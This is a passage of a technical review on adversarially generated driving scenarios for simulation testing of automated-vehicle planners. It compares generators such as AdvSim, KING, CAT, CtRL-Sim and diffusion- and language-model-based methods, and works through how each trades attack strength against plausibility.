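# Measuring the Plausibility of Adversarially Generated Driving Scenarios

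## Planners, simulated traffic and adversarial test scenarios

Adversarial scenario generation tests automated vehicles in simulation. An algorithm takes a traffic scene, usually one recorded on a public road, and changes how another road user behaves until the automated vehicle crashes or nearly crashes. Developers use the method because dangerous situations are too rare on real roads to wait for. But the algorithm can also cause a crash through behaviour that no real driver would show, and such a crash may reveal nothing about the vehicle. Researchers have therefore proposed measures of how plausible a scenario would be in real traffic.

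### The planner and the ego vehicle

The software of an automated vehicle commonly has three modules. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines them as perception, which locates surrounding objects from sensor data; planning, which chooses a path; and control, which makes the vehicle follow that path. The planner is the planning module, which decides how the vehicle moves given the road and the other road users. The ego vehicle is the one that the planner under test drives.

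Some planners minimise a hand-written cost function, some are neural networks that imitate human drivers, and some combine the two. A tester can mostly ignore these differences and treat the planner as a black box that takes in a traffic situation and outputs a motion. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) defines that motion for nuPlan, a widely used benchmark, as a list of future positions and headings at set times. The list need not be drivable. A controller steers and accelerates a simplified model of a car to follow the list as closely as it can, and the ego vehicle takes the path that the model takes.

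### Driving logs and the shortage of crashes

A driving log records real traffic as the positions and speeds of all road users over time. The nuPlan log contains 1,282 hours of traffic from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Karnchanachari and colleagues recorded it using human-driven cars fitted with cameras and lidar (laser range sensors). Software later detected objects in the lidar scans and joined the detections into one track per object, with its position, heading, size and velocity. The log also includes a detailed map and traffic light states, which the software inferred from whether vehicles were moving or waiting.

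A log is therefore an estimate of what happened. It is a good estimate because the software can use later frames to correct earlier ones, but it has errors. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed difficult nuPlan scenes as recorded, and the scoring software still reported a 4.36% off-road rate and a 0.40% rate of collisions among the surrounding vehicles. Some of those vehicles may really have left the road. Most of the collisions are presumably overlaps between the estimated outlines of cars that did not touch.

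Real crashes hardly appear in such a log. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* gives a mean distance between crashes of about 500,000 miles for conventional vehicles. If we assume the recording cars averaged 20 miles per hour, 1,282 hours come to roughly 26,000 miles. At that rate, we would expect about 0.05 crashes involving the recording car, or one crash in twenty logs of this size. The expected number is somewhat higher if we include nearby vehicles that the sensors observed, but lower because the drivers were told to drive safely and the log leaves out night and heavy rain.

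*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) treats this shortage as a basic obstacle to making automated vehicles safe with machine learning. Their 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, gives an average of $10^8$ miles per fatal crash at human-level safety, or nearly 4,000 nuPlan logs under the same assumption.

The preprint also derives how the rarity of safety-critical moments affects learning. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the recorded moments is safety-critical and that only those moments carry information about avoiding crashes. The other moments then cancel out on average but add noise to each correction of the network. The variance of the correction is at least $1/\rho$ times what it would be if the developer could remove those moments, provided that the size of a moment's contribution does not depend on whether it is critical. For $\rho =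 10^{-6}$, the order of magnitude that Liu and Feng use, the factor is a million.

Models of how other people drive are limited by the same shortage. If drivers make a manoeuvre once in a million opportunities and a model predicts eleven in a million, the model overstates the manoeuvre's frequency elevenfold. The absolute error is only one in 100,000, which hardly shows in ordinary traffic. Several measures of plausibility rely on such models.

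### Replaying a scene with one road user altered

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a scenario as a sequence of traffic scenes in which road users, infrastructure and environmental conditions interact over a set period. Ding and colleagues divide it into the static environment (road shape, signs, lights), the initial condition of the moving objects, and their behaviour from then on. An adversarial test typically keeps the recorded environment, keeps or slightly shifts the starting positions, and rewrites the behaviour of one road user, called the adversary. The other simulated road users are called background agents.

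The simulator then advances in short steps, ten per second in the set-up of Peng and colleagues. Write $m$ for the map, $x_t$ for the recent states of all road users at time $t$, $\pi$ for the planner, $C$ for the controller and $F$ for whatever moves everybody else. With the ego vehicle as number 0 and the others as 1 to $N-1$, one step is

$$s^0_{t+1} = C(\pi(m, x_t)), \qquad (s^1_{t+1}, \dots, s^{N-1}_{t+1}) = F(m, x_t).$$

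The new states become part of $x_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. The loop is closed because what the planner does at one step changes the situation it faces at the next.

A less demanding alternative is a replay ego, an ego vehicle that repeats its recorded path and cannot react. The algorithm only has to change the adversary's path until it crosses the recorded one. But the resulting collision does not involve a planner, which might have braked. A crash with a replay ego is therefore at best a candidate test that someone still has to run with a planner in the loop. According to *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), most of the recent generators it compares run the ego vehicle with an external planner in closed loop and steer a single designated attacker.

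Open-loop and closed-loop tests can lead to different assessments of the same planner. *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes further training of two planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on generated dangerous scenes. SparseDrive's collision rate in an independent closed-loop test fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD improved substantially in open loop, where the planner's output has no effect on what follows, but only modestly in closed loop.

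The background agents must also be controlled. The simplest method is to replay their recorded motion, which is faithful as long as the ego vehicle stays close to the recording car's trajectory. The replayed cars do not react when it deviates, so if the planner brakes where the human did not, the car behind drives into it. Ransiek, Reis and Sax (2024) note in *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Agents for Realistic Driving Simulation* that replayed traffic makes real drivers look more aggressive than they are, because it never gives way.

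A common remedy is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. IDM cars react only by speeding up or slowing down, and Ransiek and colleagues find such rule-based agents too accommodating. Learned models are the third option.

The choice of simulated traffic affects a planner's collision rate even when no vehicle is adversarial. Peng and colleagues ran the same planner in eight-second simulations with different surrounding traffic. Its collision rate was 1.53% among replayed vehicles, 2.33% among IDM vehicles and 1.45% among their own learned, reactive vehicles. Among vehicles from a learned model that did not update frame by frame, the rate was 8.92%, an increase due to the traffic, since the planner was unchanged.

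The adversary can likewise be fixed or reactive. A fixed adversary follows a path that the algorithm sets before the run. Every planner faces the same motion, which makes comparison easy, but if a planner slows early, the attack may happen harmlessly ahead of it. A reactive adversary follows a policy, a rule that picks its next move from the current situation. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a trajectory computed once from an initial observation and a policy that receives fresh observations at every step. A reactive adversary continues to threaten a planner that responds, but it can also answer each evasive move with a new attack, which looks more like pursuit than bad driving.

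Current test set-ups often combine several of these choices. In the highway tests from *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a black-box planner drives the ego vehicle and a learned traffic model steers one reactive adversary. The other vehicles follow IDM, and everything else replays the log.

### The search problem

Let $s$ be the logged scene and $b$ the adversary's behaviour, whether a fixed path or a policy. Running the simulation with planner $\pi$ yields a failure score $J(\pi, b, s)$, which is high when the ego vehicle crashes or comes close to it. Let $D(b, s)$ be a measure of how implausible the behaviour is in that scene. The general problem is

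$$b^{*} = \arg\max_{b} \; J(\pi, b, s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(b, s) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most implausibility the tester will accept.

The simplest failure score is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. This gives a search little guidance, because all runs without a collision score the same, however close they came to one. Developers therefore tend to use graded scores, which commonly include time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, which equals the time until contact if both vehicles hold their speeds.

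*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), an early system of this type, combines costs for collisions, traffic-rule violations, discomfort and deviation from what the recorded human driver did. It limits implausibility by restricting the adversary to motions that a simple vehicle model can execute and that avoid both the other road users and the ego vehicle's recorded path.

Other methods include the limit in the score and maximise $J - \lambda D$, where the developer picks the weight $\lambda$. This still sets a hard limit on $D$. If a collision scores 1 and harmless, perfectly plausible behaviour scores 0, the collision has the higher total only when $D$ is below $1/\lambda$, so how strict the test is depends on the choice of $\lambda$. Generators differ largely in how they provoke the failure and how they impose the limit.

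An unrestrained adversary can maximise the score by driving into an ego vehicle stopped at a red light. This works against every planner, good or bad, so the result cannot tell them apart. The same problem arises less obviously in moving traffic. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *AuthSim* that searches with an unrestricted collision objective make adversaries ram the ego vehicle from the side, or change lanes so close in front of it that no response would help. Pal and colleagues found that directly minimising time to collision can draw the adversary towards the ego vehicle's current position, causing abrupt or unavoidable collisions. They now aim the adversary at where the ego vehicle will be a little later.

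Too tight a limit also defeats the purpose of the test. When $\varepsilon$ is near zero, the adversary can do little beyond what is already in the log, and planners mostly cope with that. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) calls this a recurring tension in the field, and Rahmani and colleagues warn that overly conservative limits may hide genuine edge cases. The choice of $D$ and $\varepsilon$ therefore determines much of what a test can find. Even with a well-chosen limit, researchers dispute which of the remaining failures are planner faults and which are artefacts, meaning failures that occur only because the adversary or the simulation behaved in a way real traffic would not.

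### The example: a sudden cut-in

A cut-in is a lane change into the space just ahead of another vehicle. It is a common test scenario, and Ransiek and colleagues note that UN Regulation No. 157, which covers lane-keeping systems, includes it. One cut-in serves as the example for every measure of plausibility.

The ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A car in the next lane, the adversary, travels in the same direction at 10 m/s. It moves 3.5 m sideways, about one lane width, into the ego vehicle's path in 1.5 s. When it enters the lane, its rear bumper is 10 m ahead of the front of the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle is closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is then one second.

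This description does not specify how the sideways movement is spread over the 1.5 s, whether the adversary signals or holds its speed, how much grip the road offers, or whether the ego vehicle has begun to brake before the other car reaches its lane. Some measures need one or more of these details, and the result can depend on what the tester assumes for them.

At least six different questions apply to the cut-in, and a yes to one of them does not settle the others.

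- Is the motion possible? A real car would have to make this sideways move at this speed without losing its grip on the road.
- Is it expected? A traffic prior, which is a model learned from driving logs, assigns a probability to what each road user does next, and this move may rank high or low.
- Does it resemble recorded driving? One can compare its speeds, accelerations and gaps with those in driving logs, or with those in records of real crashes.
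- How often does it happen? The answer is a rate per encounter, per mile or per hour of real driving.
- Could a driver have avoided the crash? That depends on which reference driver one puts in the ego vehicle's place, and on how quickly and how hard that driver brakes.
- Do people find it believable? Someone who watches the scene may or may not take it for real traffic.

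## How generators provoke a failure while restraining the adversary

Every generator needs one mechanism that pushes the adversary towards a failure and another that restrains it. Early generators restrain it with a vehicle model and a few hand-written rules. Most later ones rely on a traffic prior, and they differ mainly in how much the prior can limit the push towards failure.

### Changing the adversary's controls directly

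AdvSim (2021) perturbs an ordinary trajectory. *KING*, by Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, describes an AdvSim trajectory as a sequence of states of a kinematic bicycle model, with steering and acceleration free to vary at every step. This model treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, and uses its current position, heading, speed and controls to compute where it will be a moment later. Acceleration largely determines when the adversary arrives, and steering determines where.

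In each round of the search, the algorithm alters the controls and the bicycle model turns them into a path. The planner drives against that path in simulation, and the algorithm uses the resulting cost to choose its next alteration. This is black-box optimisation, because the algorithm uses only the cost of each run and not the internal workings of the planner or the simulator. The search takes a lot of computing time, because each trial requires a full simulation and an eight-second trajectory at ten steps per second has 160 controls to set.

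KING replaces this trial and error with gradients. Its cost has three terms,

$$C = \phi_{\text{ego}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{adv}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\text{road}},$$

where $\phi_{\text{ego}}$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and the closest adversary, $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ penalises adversaries that come too near one another, and $\phi_{\text{road}}$ penalises leaving the drivable area. The bicycle model is a differentiable formula, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in any control would change the cost later on. For instance, an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration during a single step of 0.1 s raises the speed by 0.1 m/s, which puts the adversary about 0.2 m further along two seconds later. If that brings it closer to the ego vehicle, the algorithm increases the acceleration.

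Changing the adversary's controls also changes how the planner responds, but KING leaves this effect out of its gradients. The planner still reacts each time the algorithm reruns the scene, although each correction treats that response as fixed. This approximation lets the method work with planners and camera simulators that have no derivatives. Hanselmann and colleagues report a success rate 20% higher than that of black-box optimisation.

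KING uses the bicycle model and the last two cost terms to keep scenarios plausible. It also counts a run as unsuccessful if an adversary leaves the road or hits another adversary. Hanselmann and colleagues state that these cost terms determine how realistic the scenarios are, and that some of the scenarios would not be frequent in daily traffic. No term compares the adversary with a human driver. In the example, lane changes of 1.5 s and 4 s are equally acceptable if both keep the adversary on the road, and the cost is lower for whichever brings it closer to the ego vehicle.

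### Selecting among predicted paths

A motion predictor is a traffic prior that outputs several possible futures for a road user, each with a probability. CAT (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) picks one of these futures. *CtRL-Sim* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) describes CAT as searching for a path that is both likely to hit the ego vehicle and probable under the predictor, a network called DenseTNT.

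Bayes' theorem gives the corresponding factorisation. For a candidate path $b$ in scene $s$,

$$P(b \mid \text{crash}, s) \;\propto\; P(b \mid s)\; P(\text{crash} \mid b, s).$$

The predictor supplies the first factor. The second depends on what the ego vehicle will do, which CAT estimates from what it did before. If $e_1, \dots, e_K$ are the ego vehicle's paths in the last $K$ runs of the scene, a simple estimate is the share of them that $b$ would hit:

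$$P(\text{crash} \mid b, s) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\,b \text{ overlaps } e_k\,].$$

Suppose the predictor outputs three possible futures for the slower car in the example, and five earlier runs are available. These numbers are invented.

| Candidate path | Predicted probability | Earlier runs hit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 0.900 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Changes lane gradually | 0.095 | 1 of 5 | 0.019 |
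| Cuts in suddenly | 0.005 | 5 of 5 | 0.005 |

The gradual lane change has the larger product, so the rule selects it. If the developer improves the planner until it handles the gradual lane change in all five runs, that product falls to zero and the rule selects the sudden cut-in, which the predictor expects once in 200 cases. A better planner therefore faces less plausible attacks, because the rule only ranks candidates and has no threshold like $\varepsilon$ below which it rejects them.

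*SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) describes CAT in a way that gives the predictor even less influence. In its account, CAT ranks highest the candidate path that hits the most earlier runs at the earliest moment or, if none hits, the one that comes closest. The sudden cut-in then ranks first from the start, by five hits to one, and the predicted probability affects only which paths become candidates.

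Either way, CAT's adversary follows a fixed path. A path that was plausible given the first second of traffic can become implausible when the ego vehicle does something unexpected, because a human driver would react. Stoler and colleagues complain that such adversaries often drive straight at the ego vehicle without trying to avoid it.

Their own generator, SEAL, changes both the selection and the execution. It draws 32 eight-second candidates from the same predictor and gives each two scores. The first rises as the vehicles come closer, and the second rises as the ego vehicle departs from what it did in an earlier run:

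$$f_{\text{coll}} = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{b}\min_t d_t\Big), \qquad f_{\text{diff}} = 1 - \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{b}\sum_t \Delta_t\Big).$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and the adversary at time $t$, $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the ego vehicle's positions in the two runs, and $b$ is 8. A network learns to predict both scores, so SEAL can rank the candidates without simulating them. SEAL adds the two predictions and averages the sum over the last five runs.

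The second score gives credit for forcing the ego vehicle to brake hard or swerve, even without a collision, but it saturates quickly. With ten positions per second, an average shift of 10 cm over eight seconds makes the sum 8 and the score 0.63. An average shift of one metre brings the score to practically 1. The score therefore distinguishes disturbed from undisturbed ego vehicles much better than it distinguishes mild from severe disturbances.

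To make the adversary reactive, SEAL lets it follow the selected path only until shortly before the expected moment of greatest danger. A learned policy then takes over and chooses among "skills", which are sequences of ten actions. Stoler and colleagues extracted the skills from demonstrations, sorted them by whether they preceded a collision, and trained the adversary to choose from those that did. This restrains the adversary, which can only combine manoeuvres like those in the demonstrations. The demonstrations came from simulated cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, although Stoler and colleagues call the skills human-like. The policy therefore keeps the adversary close to that model's driving, including its crashes, and only indirectly close to human driving.

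### Tilting a learned policy

CtRL-Sim builds the attack into the traffic model. Rowe and colleagues replayed recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a simulator and gave every vehicle separate rewards for reaching its goal, keeping away from other vehicles and keeping away from the road edge. The second reward rises with the distance to the nearest vehicle, up to 15 m, and drops by 10 in a collision. The return is the sum of a reward from the current moment to the end of the scene.

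The model then learns two things from the data: which returns $G$ are likely in a given situation $s$, and which actions $a$ drivers take in situations that end with a given return. To drive a vehicle, it first samples a return and then an action that fits it:

$$G \sim p(G \mid s), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid s, G).$$

Sampled in this way, the vehicle imitates the recorded traffic. To change its behaviour, the tester replaces the first distribution by

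$$p_\kappa(G \mid s) \;\propto\; p(G \mid s)\, e^{\kappa G}.$$

This operation is called exponential tilting. Setting $\kappa = 0$ leaves the distribution unchanged. A positive $\kappa$ shifts probability towards high returns, and so towards careful driving, while a negative $\kappa$ shifts it towards low returns, so the model produces actions typical of driving that ends badly. Each of the three returns has its own $\kappa$, so a tester can ask for a vehicle that risks collisions but stays on the road.

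Tilting multiplies the odds between two returns by $e^{\kappa\,\Delta G}$, where $\Delta G$ is the difference between them. Suppose a safe outcome has probability 0.99, a dangerous one has probability 0.01, and the dangerous one's return is one unit lower. At $\kappa = -5$ the dangerous outcome has a probability of 60%, and at $\kappa = -10$ it has 99.6%. At $\kappa = -50$ the factor is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the dangerous outcome would dominate even if the model had given it a probability of only $10^{-20}$. No driving log can show whether a probability that small is correct.

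Rowe and colleagues report a failure that fits this arithmetic. When they set the tilt for vehicle collisions to $-50$, the controlled vehicle behaved erratically and implausibly, which they attribute to returns outside the range the model had learned. They found that tilts between $-25$ and $25$ generally produced more plausible behavior. The method restrains the adversary through the learned link between returns and actions, which holds only for returns in the training data.

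Ordinary logs contain few bad returns, which also limits the attack. Rowe and colleagues ran a tilted adversary against a planner in 1,000 two-vehicle scenes. The planner was a copy of the same model, tilted toward careful driving. At $\kappa = -10$ the adversary hit the planner in 10.0% of scenes, hardly more than the 8.7% at $\kappa = +10$. They then trained the model further on a mix of real driving and 3,577 CAT scenarios, about 60% of which contained a collision. The rate at $\kappa = -10$ rose to 33.8%, compared with 61.4% for CAT itself.

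The further training produced more collisions, but it also made the adversary's motion less like recorded driving. Rowe and colleagues measured how far the adversary's speeds, accelerations and gaps departed from recorded ones, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. At $\kappa = -10$, the departure rose from 10.8 to 17.4 with the further training, close to CAT's 18.7. The model had presumably learned to crash the way CAT's adversaries do. But its adversary remains reactive, unlike CAT's, and its collisions happened at slightly lower speed (6.3 m/s against 6.9 m/s).

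### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. For training, developers take recorded trajectories and add random noise to them in many small steps until only noise is left. A network learns to reverse these steps. To generate a new trajectory, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. At step $k$ it draws the next, slightly cleaner version from a normal distribution,

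$$z^{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where the network computes the mean $\mu_k$ from the current noisy version $z^k$, the map and the recent traffic, and a fixed schedule sets the variance $\Sigma_k$. Since the network has learned from real driving, the final trajectory resembles real driving.

Guidance adds the attack. The developer defines an objective $J$ that is high for dangerous trajectories and shifts the mean in the direction that increases it:

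$$z^{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k + \Sigma_k\, g,\; \Sigma_k), \qquad g = \nabla J(\mu_k).$$

Suppose the gradient is 2 per metre for one coordinate, such as the adversary's sideways position two seconds ahead. While the standard deviation is still 0.5 m, the shift is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ m. Near the end, when the standard deviation is 0.05 m, the shift is 5 mm. The network processes the result again after every shift and can move it back towards ordinary driving, so the prior influences each step. The shift is also a form of exponential tilting, because multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{gz}$ moves its mean by exactly $\Sigma g$.

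*AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) brought this technique to adversarial scenarios. Its diffusion model works on a compressed description of the traffic, which a decoder turns into accelerations and steering angles and passes through a bicycle model. In ordinary traffic simulation, 11.9% of the background vehicles hit an obstacle or left the drivable area, compared with 22.8% when the diffusion model worked on raw trajectories instead.

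The objective in AdvDiffuser is a small network that predicts the total future reward of a trajectory. Collisions with the ego vehicle raise the reward, while collisions among other vehicles and driving off the road lower it. Xie and colleagues first trained this network on driving logs, with a randomly chosen vehicle as the target. To attack a new planner, they adjusted only this network and left the traffic model unchanged. Collision rates rose for every new planner within 90 adjustment steps.

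In the nuPlan system of Pal and colleagues, the tester writes the objective by hand, in the form of an energy that guidance lowers. For cut-ins it is the mean squared distance between the adversary and the centreline of the ego vehicle's lane,

$$E_{\text{lc}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{\tau} \delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the sideways distance at step $k$ of the predicted trajectory and $\tau$ is the number of steps. The guidance switches on when the distance between the two vehicles along the road meets a set condition. Another energy makes the adversary slow down, a third keeps it on the road, and the tester can apply braking and cut-in one after the other.

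Suppose the adversary in the example covers the 3.5 m at a steady rate and the prediction spans eight seconds. The energy is about 0.77 m² if the manoeuvre takes 1.5 s and about 2.04 m² if it takes 4 s. So the objective favours the abrupt manoeuvre, and only the traffic prior favours a normal one. The energy also contains no term for the gap. The trigger that the tester sets largely determines whether the adversary enters the lane 10 m or 40 m ahead of the ego vehicle, so the prior has limited control over the gap, the feature that makes this cut-in dangerous.

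Pal and colleagues apply guidance only late in denoising, when little noise remains, because earlier the model's estimate of the finished trajectory is poor, and so is any gradient computed from it. They hand-picked 25 scenes in which a cut-in combined with braking was geometrically possible, and acknowledge that they cannot rule out unintended selection bias. The share of all scenarios in which the ego vehicle was at fault for a collision rose from 4% without an adversary to 23% for one planner and 26% for the other.

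### Threats proposed by language models

Hand-written objectives require someone who can express a dangerous manoeuvre as a formula. *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives this task to a large language model. The user describes an attack in words, such as overtaking that ends in a collision. GPT-4o classifies the request as weak, medium or strong, chooses numerical weights from a range set for that level, and writes the code for the objective. If a test run fails, a second prompt has the model repair the code. The objective then guides a diffusion model trained on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded city scenes.

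The language model influences only what the adversary aims at. Two fixed, hand-written objectives provide the restraint. One keeps the adversary on the road and away from third vehicles, and the other does the same for the background agents. Peng and colleagues added the objectives one at a time in tests against a rule-based planner. Without guidance, the adversary hit the ego vehicle in 1.3% of cases and left the road in 11.4%. The attack objective alone raised these rates to 39.7% and 13.2%. Adding the restraint on the adversary lowered its off-road rate to 10.7% and its collision rate by only half a percentage point.

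Some of the implausible behaviour in the finished scenarios comes from the traffic model used as the prior. Without guidance, its designated adversary collided with third vehicles in 6.1% of cases, more than the 4.9% under full guidance. Weakening the attack would not remove this behaviour.

A language model can also control the adversary directly. *AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has Gemini 2.5 Pro drive in simulated highway traffic. Every ten frames, the model receives the user's instruction, the vehicles' positions and speeds, and a picture of the scene, and it outputs accelerations for the next ten frames. A second instance of the model checks whether the plan advances the instructed collision and whether it breaks any rules. If the plan fails, the second instance returns it with reasons.

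The resulting motion follows the instruction but is jerky. AnchorDrive therefore keeps only a few anchor points from it, each a position and a time, such as the start of the lane change and the moment of contact. A diffusion model trained on German highway traffic then generates new trajectories for all vehicles, guided to pass close to the anchors, stay on the road and avoid unintended collisions. The language model determines the manoeuvre and its timing, while the diffusion model determines how the vehicles move between the anchors. If the language model places the adversary 10 m ahead of a much faster car, the diffusion model can smooth the approach, but the adversary must still end up about 10 m ahead of that car.

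Regeneration lowered the collision rate from 0.91 to 0.86. The language model controls the ego vehicle as well as the adversary. In Jiang and colleagues' example of a cut-in, it has the ego vehicle hold its speed while the adversary moves in front and slows down. A collision then shows that the generator carried out the instruction, and a separate test is needed to find out whether a planner would also crash.

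Jiang and colleagues also compared AnchorDrive with their own versions of LD-Scene and LLMscenario. In LLMscenario, a language model edits the recorded trajectories directly, with no diffusion model afterward. The mismatch between generated and recorded speeds and accelerations was 7.64 for LLMscenario, 1.15 for AnchorDrive and 0.72 for LD-Scene. LD-Scene was the closest to recorded driving but had the lowest collision rate, at 0.69. LLMscenario also had fewer collisions than AnchorDrive (0.83), and its motion was far less realistic, so letting a language model write trajectories without a traffic prior had no advantage over AnchorDrive on either measure.

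### Reinforcement learning with a naturalness reward

The adversary can also learn to attack by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, it drives against the planner many times and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward. If only collisions earn a reward, it learns to ram. Developers can add a second reward for natural behaviour, commonly one derived from imitation of recorded drivers. A simple version is

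$$r_t = r_t^{\text{attack}} + w \log \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_H$ is a policy that imitates human drivers and $w$ sets how much naturalness counts. An action that the imitating policy considers unlikely has a strongly negative logarithm and so reduces the reward.

The three candidate paths from the CAT example show the effect of $w$. Treat each path as a single action and let a collision be worth 1. The sudden cut-in earns $1 + w \log 0.005$ and keeping the lane earns $w \log 0.9$, so the cut-in is better when $w$ is below about 0.19. Above that, the adversary keeps its lane and the test finds no failure. The gradual lane change, which CAT's product selected, is not the best choice at any $w$, because its one-in-five chance of a collision is worth only 0.2. This reward and CAT's product both combine danger with probability, but they can pick different attacks from the same candidates.

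Another version of the naturalness reward comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell recorded driving from the adversary's. The adversary's reward is higher when the discriminator is less certain. Training alternates between the two, and the adversary gradually loses the habits that distinguished it from recorded drivers. A third version rewards closeness to the adversary's recorded trajectory. Stoler and colleagues criticise a reactive generator that defines realism this way as sensitive to changes in the situation. Once the ego vehicle has departed from the recording, a sensible driver in the adversary's position would too.

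All these rewards are unreliable in situations that the log does not contain, and the adversary visits many such situations during its long training. When the imitating policy or the discriminator wrongly rates a dangerous action there as natural, the adversary receives a high reward for taking it, so it tends to learn such actions. CAT has much less opportunity to exploit these errors because it can choose only among a few dozen predicted paths.

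The naturalness reward applies only during training. After that, nothing checks the policy's individual manoeuvres unless the developer adds a check.

### The price of a stronger attack

Several of these methods approximate the same ideal. Let $p(b)$ be the probability of behaviour $b$ under the traffic prior and $J(b)$ its failure score, and tilt the prior by the score:

$$p_\kappa(b) \;\propto\; p(b)\, e^{\kappa J(b)}.$$

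A larger $\kappa$ means a stronger attack. Guided diffusion aims to sample from this distribution step by step. Reinforcement learning leads to a similar distribution, with $\kappa = 1/w$, if the penalty measures how far the adversary's whole policy departs from $\pi_H$.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\,(p_\kappa(b)/p(b))$ over the generated behaviours, measures how far the tilted distribution has moved from ordinary driving. As $\kappa$ increases, the mean failure score grows at the rate $\text{Var}(J)$ and the divergence grows at the rate $\kappa\,\text{Var}(J)$, with both variances taken under $p_\kappa$. Each further unit of mean failure score therefore adds $\kappa$ units of divergence, an amount that increases as the attack gets stronger.

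Suppose that 1% of the behaviours under the prior lead to a crash and that $J$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Raising the crash rate to 50% requires a divergence from the prior of about 1.6. Raising it from 50% to 90% requires a further 2.2, although the crash rate rises by less. No distribution can reach these crash rates with less divergence, and a real generator needs more because its gradients are approximate and its models are imperfect.

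Measurements on CtRL-Sim show the same pattern. After the further training, changing $\kappa$ from $+10$ to $-10$ (negative values produce the attack in that system) raised the collision rate from 18.5% to 33.8% and the departure from recorded motion from 12.6 to 17.4. Extreme caution also increased the departure, to 15.6 at $\kappa = +50$.

The relation is looser between different methods. Xie and colleagues ran several generators against one rule-based planner on nuScenes. The generators included STRIVE, which searches the internal variables of a learned traffic model, and a reinforcement-learning adversary with no stated naturalness reward. The third column below shows how much the distributions of speed, acceleration and time to collision differ from recorded ones, with 0 meaning no difference.

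| Traffic | Ego vehicle collisions | Difference from recorded motion | Background vehicles in other collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed log | 8.45% | 0.14 | 0.00% |
| STRIVE | 10.33% | 2.64 | 0.43% |
| Reinforcement-learning adversary | 10.56% | 7.48 | 5.21% |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% | 2.49 | 0.27% |
| AdvSim | 18.54% | 3.48 | 0.94% |

AdvSim caused by far the most collisions, and its scenarios were further from recorded traffic than those of STRIVE or AdvDiffuser, as one would expect from a direct search over the controls. The reinforcement-learning adversary's scenarios were the furthest from recorded traffic but added few collisions, so high implausibility does not indicate an effective attack. With no adversary present (first row), the planner collided in 8.45% of scenes, and three of the four generators raised that rate by only two or three percentage points.

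Such figures are not comparable across studies. The LD-Scene experiments also used nuScenes and a rule-based planner, but in them AdvSim reached 24.7% and STRIVE reached 22.7%, the latter more than twice what Xie and colleagues obtained for STRIVE. The two studies used different implementations and counted collisions differently.

Peng and colleagues compared weak, medium and strong attacks in LD-Scene, and the collision rate also stopped rising after the medium level. From weak to medium, the collision rate rose from 30.6% to 40.8% and the adversary's off-road rate from 10.8% to 12.5%. From medium to strong, the collision rate fell slightly to 39.3%, while the off-road rate rose to 14.5% and the adversary's sideways acceleration grew by about a tenth.

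## Whether the adversary's motion is physically possible

An adversary's motion is physically feasible if a real vehicle could have driven the same path at the same speeds on the same road surface, regardless of how the motion affects the ego vehicle. If a simulated car jumps a lane width sideways in a tenth of a second, the motion is infeasible even when it happens 200 m ahead and any planner could cope with it. A car can also cut in well within its physical limits and still leave the ego vehicle no way to avoid a crash.

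In *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat feasibility as a hard constraint. They treat reasonably realistic behavior by road users as a soft constraint, which a dangerous scenario may have to break.

### The kinematic bicycle model

Many generators, including AdvSim, KING and LD-Scene, rely for feasibility on the kinematic bicycle model, with its one front and one rear wheel. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, write it as

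$$\dot X = V\cos(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot Y = V\sin(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{V}{l_r}\sin\beta,$$

$$\dot V = u_1, \qquad \dot\delta = u_2, \qquad \beta = \arctan\!\Big(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta\Big).$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ give the position of the car's centre of gravity, $V$ is the car's speed and $\psi$ is its heading. The angle between the front wheel and the car's body is $\delta$. The distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles are $l_f$ and $l_r$, and $\beta$ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre of gravity moves. The two inputs are the acceleration $u_1$ and the rate $u_2$ at which $\delta$ changes.

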